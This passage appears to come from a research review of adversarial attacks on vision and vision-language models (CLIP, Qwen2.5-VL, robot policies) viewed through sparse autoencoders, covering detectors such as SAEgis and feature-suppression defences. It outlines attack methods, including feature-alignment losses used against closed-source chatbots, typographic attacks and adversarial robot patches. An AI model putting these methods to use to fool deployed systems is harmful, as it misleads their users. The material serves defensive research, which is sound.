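The correlation of 0.79 in eight dimensions is harder to explain by a lack of dimensions than the correlation of 0.89 in two. But with a weight decay of 0.1, which Stevinson and colleagues use for their other networks, the correlation is only 0.14. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities by accident. The table supports the narrower claim that heavy weight decay changes which classes an attack disturbs, but it doesn't show that the networks became easier to fool.

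The width of the bottleneck made almost no difference to how well attacks worked. At a budget of 2/255, the vision transformer's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten. The team uses this to argue that vulnerability isn't just due to a lack of capacity, since a wider bottleneck did improve accuracy on blurred or noisy images, from 50.2% to 77.2%. But the network was also about as easy to fool even when every class had its own dimension in the last layer, so the attack exploits either interference in earlier layers or something else. This fits the team's position that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and that it may matter most when a model is short of capacity.

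Another result makes it risky to extend the findings to CLIP. The team took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and its 14-million-image parent dataset, then added a two-dimensional bottleneck for CIFAR-10. Accuracy was near 100%, and the class directions were evenly spaced, but their order varied at random between training runs. The networks trained only on CIFAR-10 had tended to learn similar arrangements, with "cat" near "dog", for example. A large pretrained model may have no such shared pattern in its last layer for attacks to follow. The method also needs features with known labels, so applying it to the middle layers of a large model requires finding the features first, with an SAE or a similar method.

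### Pulling a CLIP vector towards another picture

Many attacks on CLIP don't use class labels. The attacker picks a target image, say a photograph of a gibbon, and changes the panda until CLIP gives the two pictures similar vectors. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}), f(x_{\text{tar}})\big)$$

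within an $\ell_\infty$ budget, where $f$ gives the image's CLS vector. They do this on several CLIP encoders at once and use the result to attack commercial chatbots that can describe images. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes matching this one global vector as the typical approach in earlier work, and objects that it discards the detail in the patches.

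If such an attack succeeds, the attacked panda's final vector is close to the gibbon photograph's, because the attacker optimised for that. An SAE on the last layer's CLS token would very likely show "gibbon" features, and probably also features for the branches and lighting in that photograph. These features don't indicate how the perturbation produced the match, so target-class activity in late layers is weak evidence for any of the three explanations.

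Jia and colleagues also align the patch tokens of the two images. They group each image's patch vectors into three or five clusters, then add a second loss that pairs up the clusters across the images with the least total mismatch and pulls each pair together. Under this attack, gibbon-like patch features at the encoder's output are also a direct result of the loss.

Attacks that match a target's internal representation predate CLIP, and some do so at hidden layers. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that makes an image's representation at a chosen hidden layer match that of a target image. When they converted the attacked image's representation back into a picture, it looked like the target. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes an attack that can match any target representation at any layer. In an ordinary feedforward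 classifier, the layers after the matched one are computed from it, so target-class activity is informative only in earlier layers.

Another useful test would be to measure features in a CLIP model that the attacker never used. If a perturbation computed on one model raises "gibbon" features in another, the optimisation can't have raised them directly, though shared patterns or shared geometry could explain the transfer. Some of the commercial chatbots describe the target when shown the attacked image, which hints at such transfer, but outsiders can't inspect their internal features.

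Some attacks on CLIP don't produce a clear new concept. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (2023) used a tool that finds a caption to fit a CLIP vector. For several attacked images the caption's meaning changed completely, but for several others it only became vaguer. The vaguer captions might mean that the attack weakened the original class's features without switching on the target class's, but captions are too crude a measure to confirm this.

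### The missing count for CLIP

The preliminary SAE work by Stevinson and colleagues on CLIP counts active dictionary features without sorting them by class. Related studies use different kinds of images. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) identifies dictionary features that matter for written-word attacks. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) applies SAEs to natural adversarial images, which are difficult without an added targeted perturbation.

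*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) finds that CLIP neurons combine largely unrelated concepts, so "elephant" can count as evidence for "dog". The researchers used such links to write image descriptions that mention a cat along with words that favour "dog", then used a text-to-image model to generate pictures that CLIP misclassified. In these pictures, an unrelated concept pushes the model towards the wrong class, much as the superposition account predicts, but that concept is clearly visible. It is still unknown whether a faint perturbation can activate the same combinations.

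## Do attacks switch on texture features, and the same ones each time?

Some dictionary features repeatedly become active under attack, on both photographs and medical images. In early layers, even quite different attacks activate many of the same features. It is still unclear whether these are texture features, because nobody seems to have published a check of what activates them on clean images.

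Most of the evidence comes from *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which presents a detector called SAEgis. The detector works inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes an image and a written prompt and answers in text. The model's vision encoder turns the image into tokens, and a projection layer converts them into a form the language model can use. TopK SAEs were trained at nine places in the model. Each SAE has 32,768 dictionary features, 64 of which are active per token.

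### How SAEgis chooses its features

The team asked the model to describe each image and recorded the activation $a_{i,t}$ of every dictionary feature $i$ at every image token $t$. If $n_i(x)$ is the number of tokens in image $x$ on which the feature is active, its score is

$$\mathrm{score}_i(x) = \max_t a_{i,t}(x) \cdot \log\big(1 + n_i(x)\big)$$

Because of the logarithm, a strong response on a few tokens can score as high as a weak response on many. With natural logarithms, a feature that reaches 4.0 on a single token scores about 2.8, the same as one that peaks at 0.6 and is active on 100 tokens. With the plain count $n_i(x)$ instead, the second feature would score 15 times as much as the first.

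The team then subtracted each feature's average score on clean images from its average on attacked ones and kept the 256 features with the largest differences, less than 1% of the dictionary. For a new image with $|T|$ tokens, the detector counts how many of this selected set $S$ are active on an average token:

$$N(x) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t} \sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[a_{i,t}(x) > 0\big]$$

SAEgis flags the image if $N(x)$ is above a threshold that only 2% of a separate set of clean images exceed, so setting the threshold requires no attacked images. But the separate set has only 100 images, so the threshold depends on the two or three with the highest counts. The SAE always activates 64 features per token, so a higher count means that the selected features have replaced others. SAEgis can therefore detect a swap of features that would not show up in L0.

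The tests use three attacks. SSA-CWA is the oldest and weakest. M-Attack and FOA-Attack (the method of Jia and colleagues) are newer and similar in design. Both pull an image's representation towards that of a target image. The images come from NIPS17 (photographs from an attack competition), LLaVA (photographs for training chatbots) and a medical collection. For each dataset, the team used 800 clean and 100 attacked images to select features, and tested those features on 100 clean and 100 attacked images.

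### Which features recur?

At the projection layer, a substantial part of the 256 selected features was the same across all three datasets for every attack tested. Chance can't explain this overlap, because two random selections of 256 from 32,768 features would share two on average, or about 13 if only 5,000 features ever fired on images. An attack may simply add similar static to every picture, so a feature that responds to the static would activate more strongly on both a panda and a chest X-ray.

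In a harder test, the team chose features using one attack, SSA-CWA, and tried to use them to detect another, M-Attack. The table gives recall, the share of attacked images that the detector flagged. The last column shows recall at the projection layer when the team chose the features using M-Attack itself.

| Images | First vision block | Projection layer | Three layers combined | Projection layer, same attack |
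|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 | 91% | 35% | 99% | 95% |
| LLaVA | 98% | 58% | 99% | 86% |
| Medical | 83% | 30% | 90% | 79% |

So features carry over to a new attack if they were chosen early in the network, but mostly not if they were chosen late. A layer in between, block 10 of the vision encoder, fits this trend, with a recall of 56% on the medical images. A better threshold would not have helped the projection layer on NIPS17, because the counts for clean and attacked images overlapped heavily there.

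The selected features show the same pattern. SSA-CWA shares many of its 256 features with the two newer attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, in the first vision block, but fewer in later layers. The features selected for M-Attack and FOA-Attack are almost identical in the first block and remain similar throughout. Because those two attacks are so alike, the evidence effectively compares two kinds of attack, tested in one direction.

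Part of the drop at the projection layer comes from the layer, not the SAE. The team also built a detector that compares an image's ordinary activations with the averages for clean and attacked images. At the projection layer, its recall on NIPS17 fell to 4% when the attack changed, but on the medical images it still caught 88% of attacks, compared with 30% for the dictionary features. The two attacks evidently shared something at that layer that the 256 selected features did not capture.

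*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a simple detector for CLIP. The detector measures how close an image's vector is to where attacks usually push image vectors. It performs reasonably well, but it relies on the assumption that all attacks produce similar shifts.

In older work, Mikriukov and colleagues found that different attacks share directions in the deepest layers, which seems to conflict with the newer results, but they held the target class fixed. When they pooled attacks on ResNet-50 aimed at "taxi", most of the directions from vehicles, animals and fruit fell into two large groups, regardless of which of three gradient attacks had produced them. This overlap isn't surprising, since every successful attack has to resemble its target in late layers. If the targets differ, only the side effects common to all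 attacks would recur, and those may be easiest to see in early layers.

This may reconcile the two results, but the SAEgis paper doesn't say how the team chose its targets. Alternatively, the gradient attacks in the older work may have been more alike than SSA-CWA and M-Attack are. Visible patches, the most unusual attack that Mikriukov and colleagues tried, also produced the most distinct directions.

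### How many features does it take?

SAEgis needed at least 128 features for stable recall when it chose features on photographs and applied them to medical images. The team infers that an attack shows up in the joint activation of many features. Diffuse activation could explain the result, but so could attacks that each activate far fewer features, because the 128 features had to cover a whole set of images. For example, if each attack strongly raised only five features, but a different five each time from a pool of 200, the detector would need most of the pool even though no individual attack was diffuse.

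Mikriukov and colleagues measured the spread more directly by counting the principal components needed to account for the change an attack causes in a late layer. For PGD on ResNet-50, about 55 of 2,048 components explained half the variance, and about 485 explained 90%. They describe this as a small subset, which is fair for the 55 components but less fair for ResNet18, where explaining 90% of the variance required 58% of the components.

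Variance doesn't measure effect on the answer, though. In a second test, the team used matrix factorisation to split the same changes into three components, then added the part of the change along one component at a time. In the examples they show, one or two components were enough to raise the target class and lower the original one, although more slowly than the full change. An attack can therefore disturb much of a layer while a narrow part of the disturbance causes most of the effect on the answer. A detector that counts active features would mainly pick up the widespread disturbance.

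### Is it texture?

SAEgis suggests that the features shared between attacks respond to high-frequency texture and edges. It infers this from the features' location in an early vision layer, since such layers generally encode these patterns. The paper shows no top-activating images for any selected feature and labels none of them.

The inference is reasonable up to a point for the first vision block, because a token there has passed through only one block and can't represent much about whole objects. But simple features can also represent colour or brightness, and an edge can be evidence of shape as easily as of texture. The inference doesn't extend to the features that recur across datasets at the projection layer, where the model's representation is much more abstract.

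The team reports no tests with random noise of the same size as the attacks, or with compressed or resized images. If random noise switched on the same 256 features, they would be features for added noise, whatever else they respond to.

There is some reason to expect attacks and noise to differ, at least in CLIP. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), researchers removed progressively more fine detail from 1,000 ImageNet pictures. CLIP's representations of clean and randomly noised pictures stayed stable even under heavy filtering, but those of attacked pictures did not, even at an attack budget of 1/255. The researchers conclude that attacks on CLIP depend critically on medium and high frequencies. Random noise is also full of fine detail, so the effect must depend on the particular detail that the attack adds. This supports a texture account at the level of pixels, but the experiment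 doesn't show which dictionary features respond.

In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) come closest to counting feature types under attack. They trained an SAE with 49,152 features on the second-to-last layer of CLIP ViT-B/16 to predict when CLIP would be wrong. They then sorted the 1,000 features that were active on the most images by label entropy, which measures how many classes a feature responds to. They treat low-entropy features as class-specific and call high-entropy ones "ambiguous or style-related".

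| Images | Ambiguous or style-related | Class-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 297 | 703 |
| Misclassified, unaltered | 414 | 586 |
| Misclassified, visibly corrupted | 384 | 616 |
| Misclassified, attacked | 373 | 627 |

Attacked images that fool CLIP activate more features without a clear class than correctly classified images. But the balance shifts further towards these features when CLIP makes an ordinary mistake, so the shift seems to accompany errors in general. An attack may preserve more class-specific activity than an ordinary mistake does, as we would expect if it increased the activity of the target class's features. The table can't confirm this because it doesn't show which classes the 627 features belong to.

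These numbers are hard to read as evidence about texture for other reasons too. Any feature that many classes share has high entropy, and Ma and colleagues note that such a feature may just be noisy. A texture feature can also have low entropy, as a feature for zebra stripes probably would. The attacked row mixes PGD with visible patches. The four rows also contain different pictures, so they don't show how an attack changes the features of a given picture. The team had also fine-tuned this SAE to help distinguish correct answers from the three kinds of error, so some of the contrast may come from that training.

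Older networks have better labels. Xu and colleagues had explicit texture labels for the units they measured under attack, but their main result doesn't separate texture from other kinds of concepts.

Even a correct label can mislead about what a unit does. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) describes a unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the texture label "spiralled". The researchers switched it off while the network classified pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a clock with the surface of a bicycle. The unit scored 18 for its contribution to shape decisions and 22 for texture decisions, so it mattered almost as much for shape as for texture.

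Pictures of this kind would be good for labeling dictionary features before an attack. If a feature that is active on bicycles is also active on the clock with bicycle texture, that is better evidence that it is a texture feature than its being in an early layer. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) offers another possible label, a score for how much a CLIP dictionary feature depends on context. The published work on these labels is about clean images.

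*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) measures texture and edges under attack, but in the pixels. It also studies a different problem, in which images are altered so heavily that their original texture disappears while the model's answer stays correct. For a small ResNet-18, texture similarity to the clean image fell to zero while accuracy stayed at 100%, and edges survived much longer than texture. A large change in texture therefore doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer.

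### Signs of tampering and causes of error

A feature can reveal that someone has altered an image without helping to change the model's answer. SAEgis doesn't need to identify which features change the answer, because a feature that responds to harmless noise is just as useful for detection as one that makes the model mistake a panda for a gibbon.

Its selection method probably favours features that respond to static. Suppose 100 attacked images each have a different target, and the "gibbon" feature's score rises by 5, but only on the image aimed at "gibbon". Its average rise is 0.05. A feature that responds to static and rises by just 0.5 on every image has an average rise of 0.5, so it ranks far higher. Target-class features are therefore less likely to reach the top 256 when the targets are more varied. If none appeared there, that would be only weak evidence that attacks don't use them.

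SAEgis gives no success rate for the attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and it counts an image as attacked even if the model still described it correctly. It therefore compares altered images with unaltered ones. FailSAE instead groups images by whether CLIP classified them correctly, so its "correct" group includes attacked images that did not fool CLIP. To find features that cause errors, it would help to compare attacks that fooled the model with attacks of the same size that failed, since both groups contain adversarial noise.

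The selected features also activate on clean images. With features and a threshold from LLaVA photographs, the single-layer detector caught 92 of 100 medical images attacked with SSA-CWA, but its precision was only 69.1%, so it also flagged about 41 of the 100 clean medical images. Clean medical images activated more of the selected features than the clean photographs used to set the threshold. Some of these features evidently respond to unfamiliar or merely different content.

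Comparing dictionary features with ordinary activations shows where the dictionary helps. The figures are averages over the three attacks, and precision is the share of flagged images that were attacked. The multi-layer rows combine the first vision block, block 10 and the projection layer.

| Detector | Same kind of images: precision / recall | New kind of images: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
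| Ordinary activations, one layer | 98.3% / 88.4% | 67.8% / 92.5% |
| Ordinary activations, several layers | 97.6% / 98.6% | 71.4% / 99.9% |
| SAEgis, one layer | 98.1% / 89.9% | 93.3% / 85.3% |
| SAEgis, several layers | 97.7% / 97.0% | 93.1% / 96.2% |

On familiar images, the SAE adds almost nothing. It helps when the images change, because the detector based on ordinary activations then flags many clean images as attacked. In the worst case, it flagged every image after the move from medical images to LLaVA photographs. This is a practical argument for SAEgis, but the crude baseline may exaggerate the advantage. A detector that compares an image with two averages is bound to do worse when the whole collection looks different, and a trained classifier on the same activations might do better. Ma and colleagues found that dictionary features beat ordinary activations even on familiar datasets,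 by 73.0% to 63.5% on ImageNet, but dictionary features scored 66.5% without the final fine-tuning of the SAE.

The team also tried to detect attacks from the SAE's reconstruction error, but it barely differed between clean and attacked images. A TopK SAE can't use extra features to represent an unusual activation, so one would expect a higher error on attacked images if the dictionary were poorly suited to them. The dictionary can apparently represent an attacked image about as well as a clean one, using a different mix of features. However, the average size of the error doesn't capture its direction, which could change under attack and affect the model's answer.

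Work on robots gives a more direct example of the difference between a feature that signals an attack and one that causes the failure. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. They trained an SAE on clean runs, switched a visible adversarial patch on and off during simulated tasks, and picked the dictionary feature whose activity followed the patch most consistently. In the model π0.5, the patch cut the success rate from 54.4% to 26.0% when it appeared ten times per run. Suppressing the feature whenever a separate detector detected the patch raised success to 32.4%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss.

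Even that gain is uncertain, because suppressing the feature only while the patch was present, with perfect knowledge of its timing, gave a success rate of only 29.2%. The feature also serves some other purpose, since success fell from 54.4% to 35.2% when Horiba and colleagues suppressed it throughout runs with no patch. The feature reliably indicated the patch, but most of the patch's damage must have come through other parts of the model.

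## Can switching features off restore the right answer?

Switching off dictionary features can restore many right answers when the attack is a word written on the image. It helps much less against a visible patch optimised to confuse a robot, and nobody seems to have published the same test for faint perturbations of CLIP's input images. Switching a feature off can also help show whether it is a cause of the error or only a sign of the attack. If the model then returns to the correct answer, "panda", that is evidence that the wrong answer depended on the feature.

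### How suppression works

1. Choose the features to suppress, usually by comparing average activations on attacked and clean images.
2. Run a new image through the model up to the SAE's layer, and encode the activation vector $h$.
3. Set the activations of the chosen features to zero, or lower them.
4. Decode the edited code and add back the leftover, the part of $h$ that the SAE could not rebuild.
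5. Pass the result to the next layer, run the rest of the model and read the answer.

If $S$ is the set of chosen features, the edited activation vector is

$$h' = h - \beta \sum_{j \in S} a_j d_j$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ removes the features' contribution, a smaller $\beta$ shrinks it, and a larger $\beta$ pushes $h$ in the opposite direction. A study that omits the leftover in step 4 needs plain reconstruction as a comparison, because reconstruction alone restored the right answer for a few attacked images at CLIP's last layer.

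Setting a feature to zero reverses an attack's effect on it only if the feature was inactive on the clean image. Suppose an attack raises a "printed text" feature from 0 to 4 and a "fur" feature from 3.0 to 3.2. Zeroing the text feature removes exactly what the attack added, but zeroing "fur" removes sixteen times what the attack added, and most of that was real evidence for the panda. Returning "fur" to 3.0 would require the clean image, which a researcher has but a working defence does not. Suppression should therefore work best on features that are inactive on clean images.

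A restored answer can also be misleading, because almost any disturbance might correct the classification of an image that lies just across a class boundary. The usual check is to suppress the same number of randomly chosen features and see whether that restores the right answer equally well.

### Words written on objects

CLIP can read, so the word "tiger" written across a photograph of something else can make it answer "tiger". To find the features involved, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* compared photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with copies to which the researchers had added words. They worked on the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 and kept every feature that was much more active, on average, on the copies:

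$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[a_j] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[a_j] + \tau$$

They set $\tau = 1$. To catch text features that this rule missed, they added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a feature already chosen. The final set had 495 of the dictionary's 49,152 features, about 1%. Setting all 495 to zero lowered CLIP's ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

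The team compared this with Defense-Prefix, a method by Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui that learns a token to put before the class name in each caption. The two are easy to combine because Defense-Prefix changes only what the text encoder receives, while the SAE changes only the image encoder. The table gives the share of attacked images that CLIP classified correctly.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs |
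|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE suppression | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The paper's claim of state-of-the-art performance is too strong. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,000 images for RTA-100, 110 for PAINT and 171 for the Materzyńska photographs, so the SAE's lead over Defense-Prefix on PAINT is about one image. Combining the two defences does no better than the better one alone on RTA-100 or PAINT, and adds eight or nine correct answers on the Materzyńska photographs. The gain over no defence is more convincing, at about 60 images on RTA-100 and 43 on the Materzyńska photographs.

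These attacks are fixed sets of images, so no attacker could adapt them to the defence. The team reports no control test of suppressing random features for written words, but it does report one for a different task, telling men from women in photographs of celebrities, where CLIP relied too much on hair colour. Suppressing "blond" features raised accuracy on the group CLIP classified least accurately from 77.8% to 81.1% in the best layers, while suppressing random features left it at 77.8% in every layer.

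Switching off a random 1% of the dictionary is a weaker control than it looks. Prisma's ReLU SAE for the last-layer CLS token, for example, has about 386 active features on an average image, and a random 1% of its dictionary would include only about four of them. The other 490 or so are already zero, so switching them off does nothing. A fairer control would use random features that are about as active on the attacked images as the chosen ones.

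### Switching off the heads that read

Two other defences against written words switch off attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention step to move information between tokens. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found heads in the later half of CLIP that carry information about written text to the CLS token. Switching them off improved performance on a version of ImageNet-100 with added words by up to 22.06% and reduced accuracy on the ordinary version by less than 1%.

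Liu and colleagues chose which attention heads to change by training a separate sparse dictionary encoder for each head's output and looking for heads whose features responded to text. In those heads, they then stopped the CLS token from taking information from the image patches.

Their random control is much more demanding. For each of five CLIP models, they switched off 20 random sets of heads, each as large as the chosen set. The effect on accuracy under attack ranged from a loss of 45.6 points to a gain of 16.5. Switching off the chosen heads raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best random set for every model, though by only 0.2 points for the largest model. On ViT-H/14, switching off random heads raised it by 7.9 points on average.

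A whole head carries far more information than a few dictionary features, so these numbers don't transfer directly to SAE suppression. But they show that removing parts of CLIP more or less blindly can sometimes restore many right answers, which makes the missing control for the 495 features a more serious gap.

Liu and colleagues suggest that suppressing SAE features can't work as well without a causal analysis of the heads, but they didn't run that method because they couldn't obtain the code. Their results also show that the heads can be found without a dictionary. The best dictionary score for ranking heads had a rank correlation with the measured effect of removing them of 0.712 on ViT-B/16 and 0.404 on ViT-H/14. A gradient score that used no dictionary reached 0.654 and 0.403. The dictionary score has the advantage of needing no images with added text.

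They acknowledge that their tests don't cover an attacker who adapts, for example with handwriting, heavily warped letters or very low contrast. Switching off these heads should also make CLIP worse at reading signs and labels when the user wants it to, and they haven't measured this effect. The same concern applies to the 495 features, since ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of reading ability.

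### Patches that confuse robots

In their main tests on the robot model π0.5, Horiba and colleagues subtracted 20% or 30% of the patch feature's contribution, because stronger suppression made the robot do worse. In the table of success rates, "with detector" means suppression was on only when the detector flagged a patch, and "perfect timing" means it was on exactly when the patch was visible.

| Attack on π0.5 | No suppression | With detector | Perfect timing | Always on |
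|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 54.6% | – | 35.2% |
| Optimised patch, 3 appearances | 46.8% | 49.2% | 52.2% | 9.4% |
| Optimised patch, 10 appearances | 26.0% | 32.4% | 29.2% | 16.2% |
| Optimised patch, always visible | 12.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Picture of a gripper, 3 appearances | 30.4% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Picture of a gripper, 10 appearances | 4.4% | 33.6% | 31.8% | 0.0% |

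The gains against the optimised patch are small. Each main setting has 500 runs, so the standard error of a difference between two rates is about three points if the runs are independent. The gain of 6.4 points at ten appearances is a little over twice that, and the gain of 2.4 points at three appearances could easily be due to chance. In a second model, SmolVLA, the gains were 1.0 and 1.4 points, and the defence lowered the success rate without a patch from 41.4% to 36.6%. When the optimised patch was always visible, suppression made both models slightly worse.

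Horiba and colleagues suppressed random features as a control, using π0.5 with ten appearances. Suppressing the chosen feature gave the highest success rate. Suppressing some random features also improved on the undefended robot, though by less, and suppressing others made it worse. So the choice of feature matters, although part of the benefit may come from disturbing the model in any way. The attacker optimised the patch only against the robot's model, and the paper reports no attack designed to defeat the detector or the suppression.

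The patch in the gripper rows is an ordinary picture of a robot gripper that nobody optimised, yet it did more damage than the optimised patch. Suppression also recovered much more of the lost success, with 58% recovered at ten appearances compared with 23% for the optimised patch. A likely reason is that the SAE, which Horiba and colleagues trained on clean robot runs, had already learned to represent grippers. The fall to zero under constant suppression fits this explanation, since the robot may need the same feature to see its own gripper, but the stronger suppression in that test could also explain the fall.

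The dictionary's small size is a limitation. It has only as many entries as the layer has dimensions, while the CLIP dictionary has 64 times as many. A single entry may well mix several concepts, which would make it hard to remove the patch's effect without removing something useful.

### Editing a concept to correct a mistake

In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead choose the concepts before training. They split a layer's activations into concept tokens, which they train to match named concepts such as "beard", and free tokens, which work like ordinary SAE features. A vision-language model labels whether each concept is present, and a segmentation model marks where it is. A decoder then turns the concept scores and locations back into activations, so a researcher can change a score and run the rest of the model on the new activations.

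Ding and colleagues edited feature scores for photographs of celebrities whose gender the model had misclassified. They raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 for men and lowered both to 0 for women. The edits corrected many of the mistakes. In a vision transformer, they were more effective in the deeper layers than in the early ones, while in ResNet-18 they were effective in both early and late layers.

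None of these photographs was adversarial, and the edits used the correct answer to decide which direction to change the representation. Adding a beard to the representation of any face should make "male" more likely, so a corrected answer shows that the model uses the concept but not that a missing beard caused the error. The paper doesn't report the results of editing randomly chosen concepts, or of applying the same edit to faces the model had already classified correctly, which would help to test whether the missing beard was the cause.

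Ding and colleagues used FGSM attacks in two other tests. In the first, they detected attacks from how uncertain the concept scores were. In the second, they measured how much an attack changed the scores at each layer, then retrained one layer at a time on clean and attacked images. Retraining generally helped more at layers whose scores had changed more. On ImageNet, retraining layer 4 of the vision transformer raised accuracy under attack from 11.8% to 29.8%, the best result for any single layer. But retraining changes the model's weights, so it doesn't test whether suppressing a concept would have undone the attack. They say they aren't proposing a defence, and they don't describe an attacker who knows about the concept scores.

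### Why faint perturbations may be harder

Written words are a good target for suppression for three reasons. First, they appear in ordinary photographs, so an SAE trained on those photographs can learn features for them, like the MILK feature in PatchSAE. Second, different words leave similar traces in the model. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, their text score ranked the heads of ViT-B/16 in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.978. A researcher can therefore choose the features once and suppress them to counter words that were not in the selection images. Third, CLIP can usually recognise a cat without text features.

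A faint perturbation may have none of these properties. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* finds that CLIP's gradients and the shifts in its representation are concentrated at medium and high image frequencies. Fur and feathers also contain detail at those frequencies, so an attack may act mostly on features that are also needed to recognize clean images.

Older evidence also suggests that the perturbations are spread across many features. *Feature Purification* (2020) tried to rebuild perturbations from a small number of learned features. Perturbations against ordinary networks were "dense", meaning that they needed more features than perturbations against networks trained to resist attacks. The experiment rebuilt pixel patterns using features from networks such as AlexNet, so it is only indirect evidence about CLIP's dictionary features.

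If the effect is diffuse, the selection rule that worked for text would miss it. Suppose an attack raises each of 200 features from 0.50 to 0.52. With $\tau = 1$, the rule selects none of them. With $\tau = 0.01$, it selects all 200, but setting them to zero removes 26 times as much activity as the attack added. The model might then fail for a new reason, so the failure would be weak evidence of whether those features had caused the original mistake.

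In the closest published experiment on CLIP, Stevinson and colleagues passed attacked images through an SAE without suppressing any features. SAEgis selects features that recur across attacks, but uses them only to detect attacks. If switching features off failed to restore the right answer, the image might still contain the necessary information. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares eight defences applied to CLIP at test time. Without a defence, CLIP classified 0.6% of attacked ImageNet images correctly. The defences raised this to between 10.1% and 60.7%, compared with 68.1% for undefended CLIP on clean images, so the right answer can still be recovered from most attacked images.

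Deciding when to suppress features would also be hard. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) varies the strength of its correction from image to image, because a defender doesn't know whether an image has been attacked or how large the perturbation budget was. For written words, Liu and colleagues found that switching off a head only when its output was unusually large cut the worst loss on clean images from 3.3 points to 0.4. This works because text makes those heads respond strongly. A perturbation that changes many features slightly might not reach that kind of threshold.

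A targeted attack may be easier to reverse in the last layers, where the target-class features are likely to be active. Suppressing "gibbon" features there could well make the model classify an attacked panda image correctly again. This would be useless as a defence, since the model would also stop recognising gibbons, and the defender would need to know the target in advance. It would be a legitimate causal test but not a very informative one, for the same reason that target-class activity in late layers is weak evidence. The same result in an early or middle layer, with equally active random features suppressed as a control, would be much stronger evidence that the attack works by imitating a gibbon.

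## Do models trained to resist attacks have different features?

Robust models seem to have different dictionary features from ordinary ones. SAEs reconstruct the activations of attack-resistant ResNet-18 networks more accurately, as expected if training had removed some features. But nobody seems to have shown in a real vision model that the missing features are the non-robust ones. In another set of ResNet-18 networks, robust training left the later layers with more features.

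Adversarial training gives a reason to expect a difference. It lets an attack raise the loss as far as the budget allows, then adjusts the model to lower it again:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training penalizes a model for relying on non-robust features. If ordinary models depend on these features as much as Ilyas and colleagues argue, a robust model should depend on them less, and its dictionary might have no entries for them.

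### Sparse codes fit robust networks better

Gorton and Lewis compared public ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, where 0 means ordinary training. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the length of the whole perturbation. A budget of 5 spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image with values between 0 and 1 would change each value by about 0.013, or roughly three of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

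TopK SAEs with $k = 8$, 16 and 32 were trained on the outputs of each network's four stages. The activations were standardised first, since a network with smaller activations would otherwise automatically have a smaller error. At the same $k$, the more robust networks consistently had lower reconstruction error.

Gorton and Lewis take the lower error as a sign of less superposition, for three reasons. A network with more superposition has more features for the SAE to learn. More of those features are active on any one image, so a limit of $k$ entries leaves more of them out. And when feature directions are close together, the SAE either registers one strong feature as several or suppresses weak activity to prevent this. They acknowledge that the error is a proxy for superposition, because nobody knows the true features of a real network.

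### Other ways to lower the error

Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. One possible explanation is that robust networks have lower-rank activations, meaning most of the variation lies in fewer directions.

Two layers with no superposition can have very different SAE reconstruction errors. In a hypothetical 512-dimensional layer where 20 directions carry 90% of the variance, a TopK SAE with $k = 32$ can reconstruct all 20, leaving an error of at most 10%. In a second layer of the same size, where the variance is random and spread evenly over all 512 directions, an SAE that keeps the 32 largest values would recover only about a third of the variance. Standardising the activations doesn't prevent this difference, because the channels can still be correlated.

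Sparser activity would also lower the error. If an image activates 10 features in one network and 40 in another, an SAE with $k = 16$ will fit the first much better, even if both networks have the same total number of features. In toy models, rarely active features lead to more superposition, so the error could fall while superposition rises.

Both quantities seem to have been measured only in a language model. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) gave seven copies of GPT-2 Small the same further training on a billion tokens of text, adding PGD attacks on the vectors that represent the input words for six of them. He then trained SAEs on one layer, with an average of 32 active entries per token. The participation ratio in the table estimates how many directions carry the variance. It uses the same formula as the effective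 number of features, applied to the variance along each principal component.

| Weight on attacked text | Attack size | Rise in loss under attack | SAE error | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
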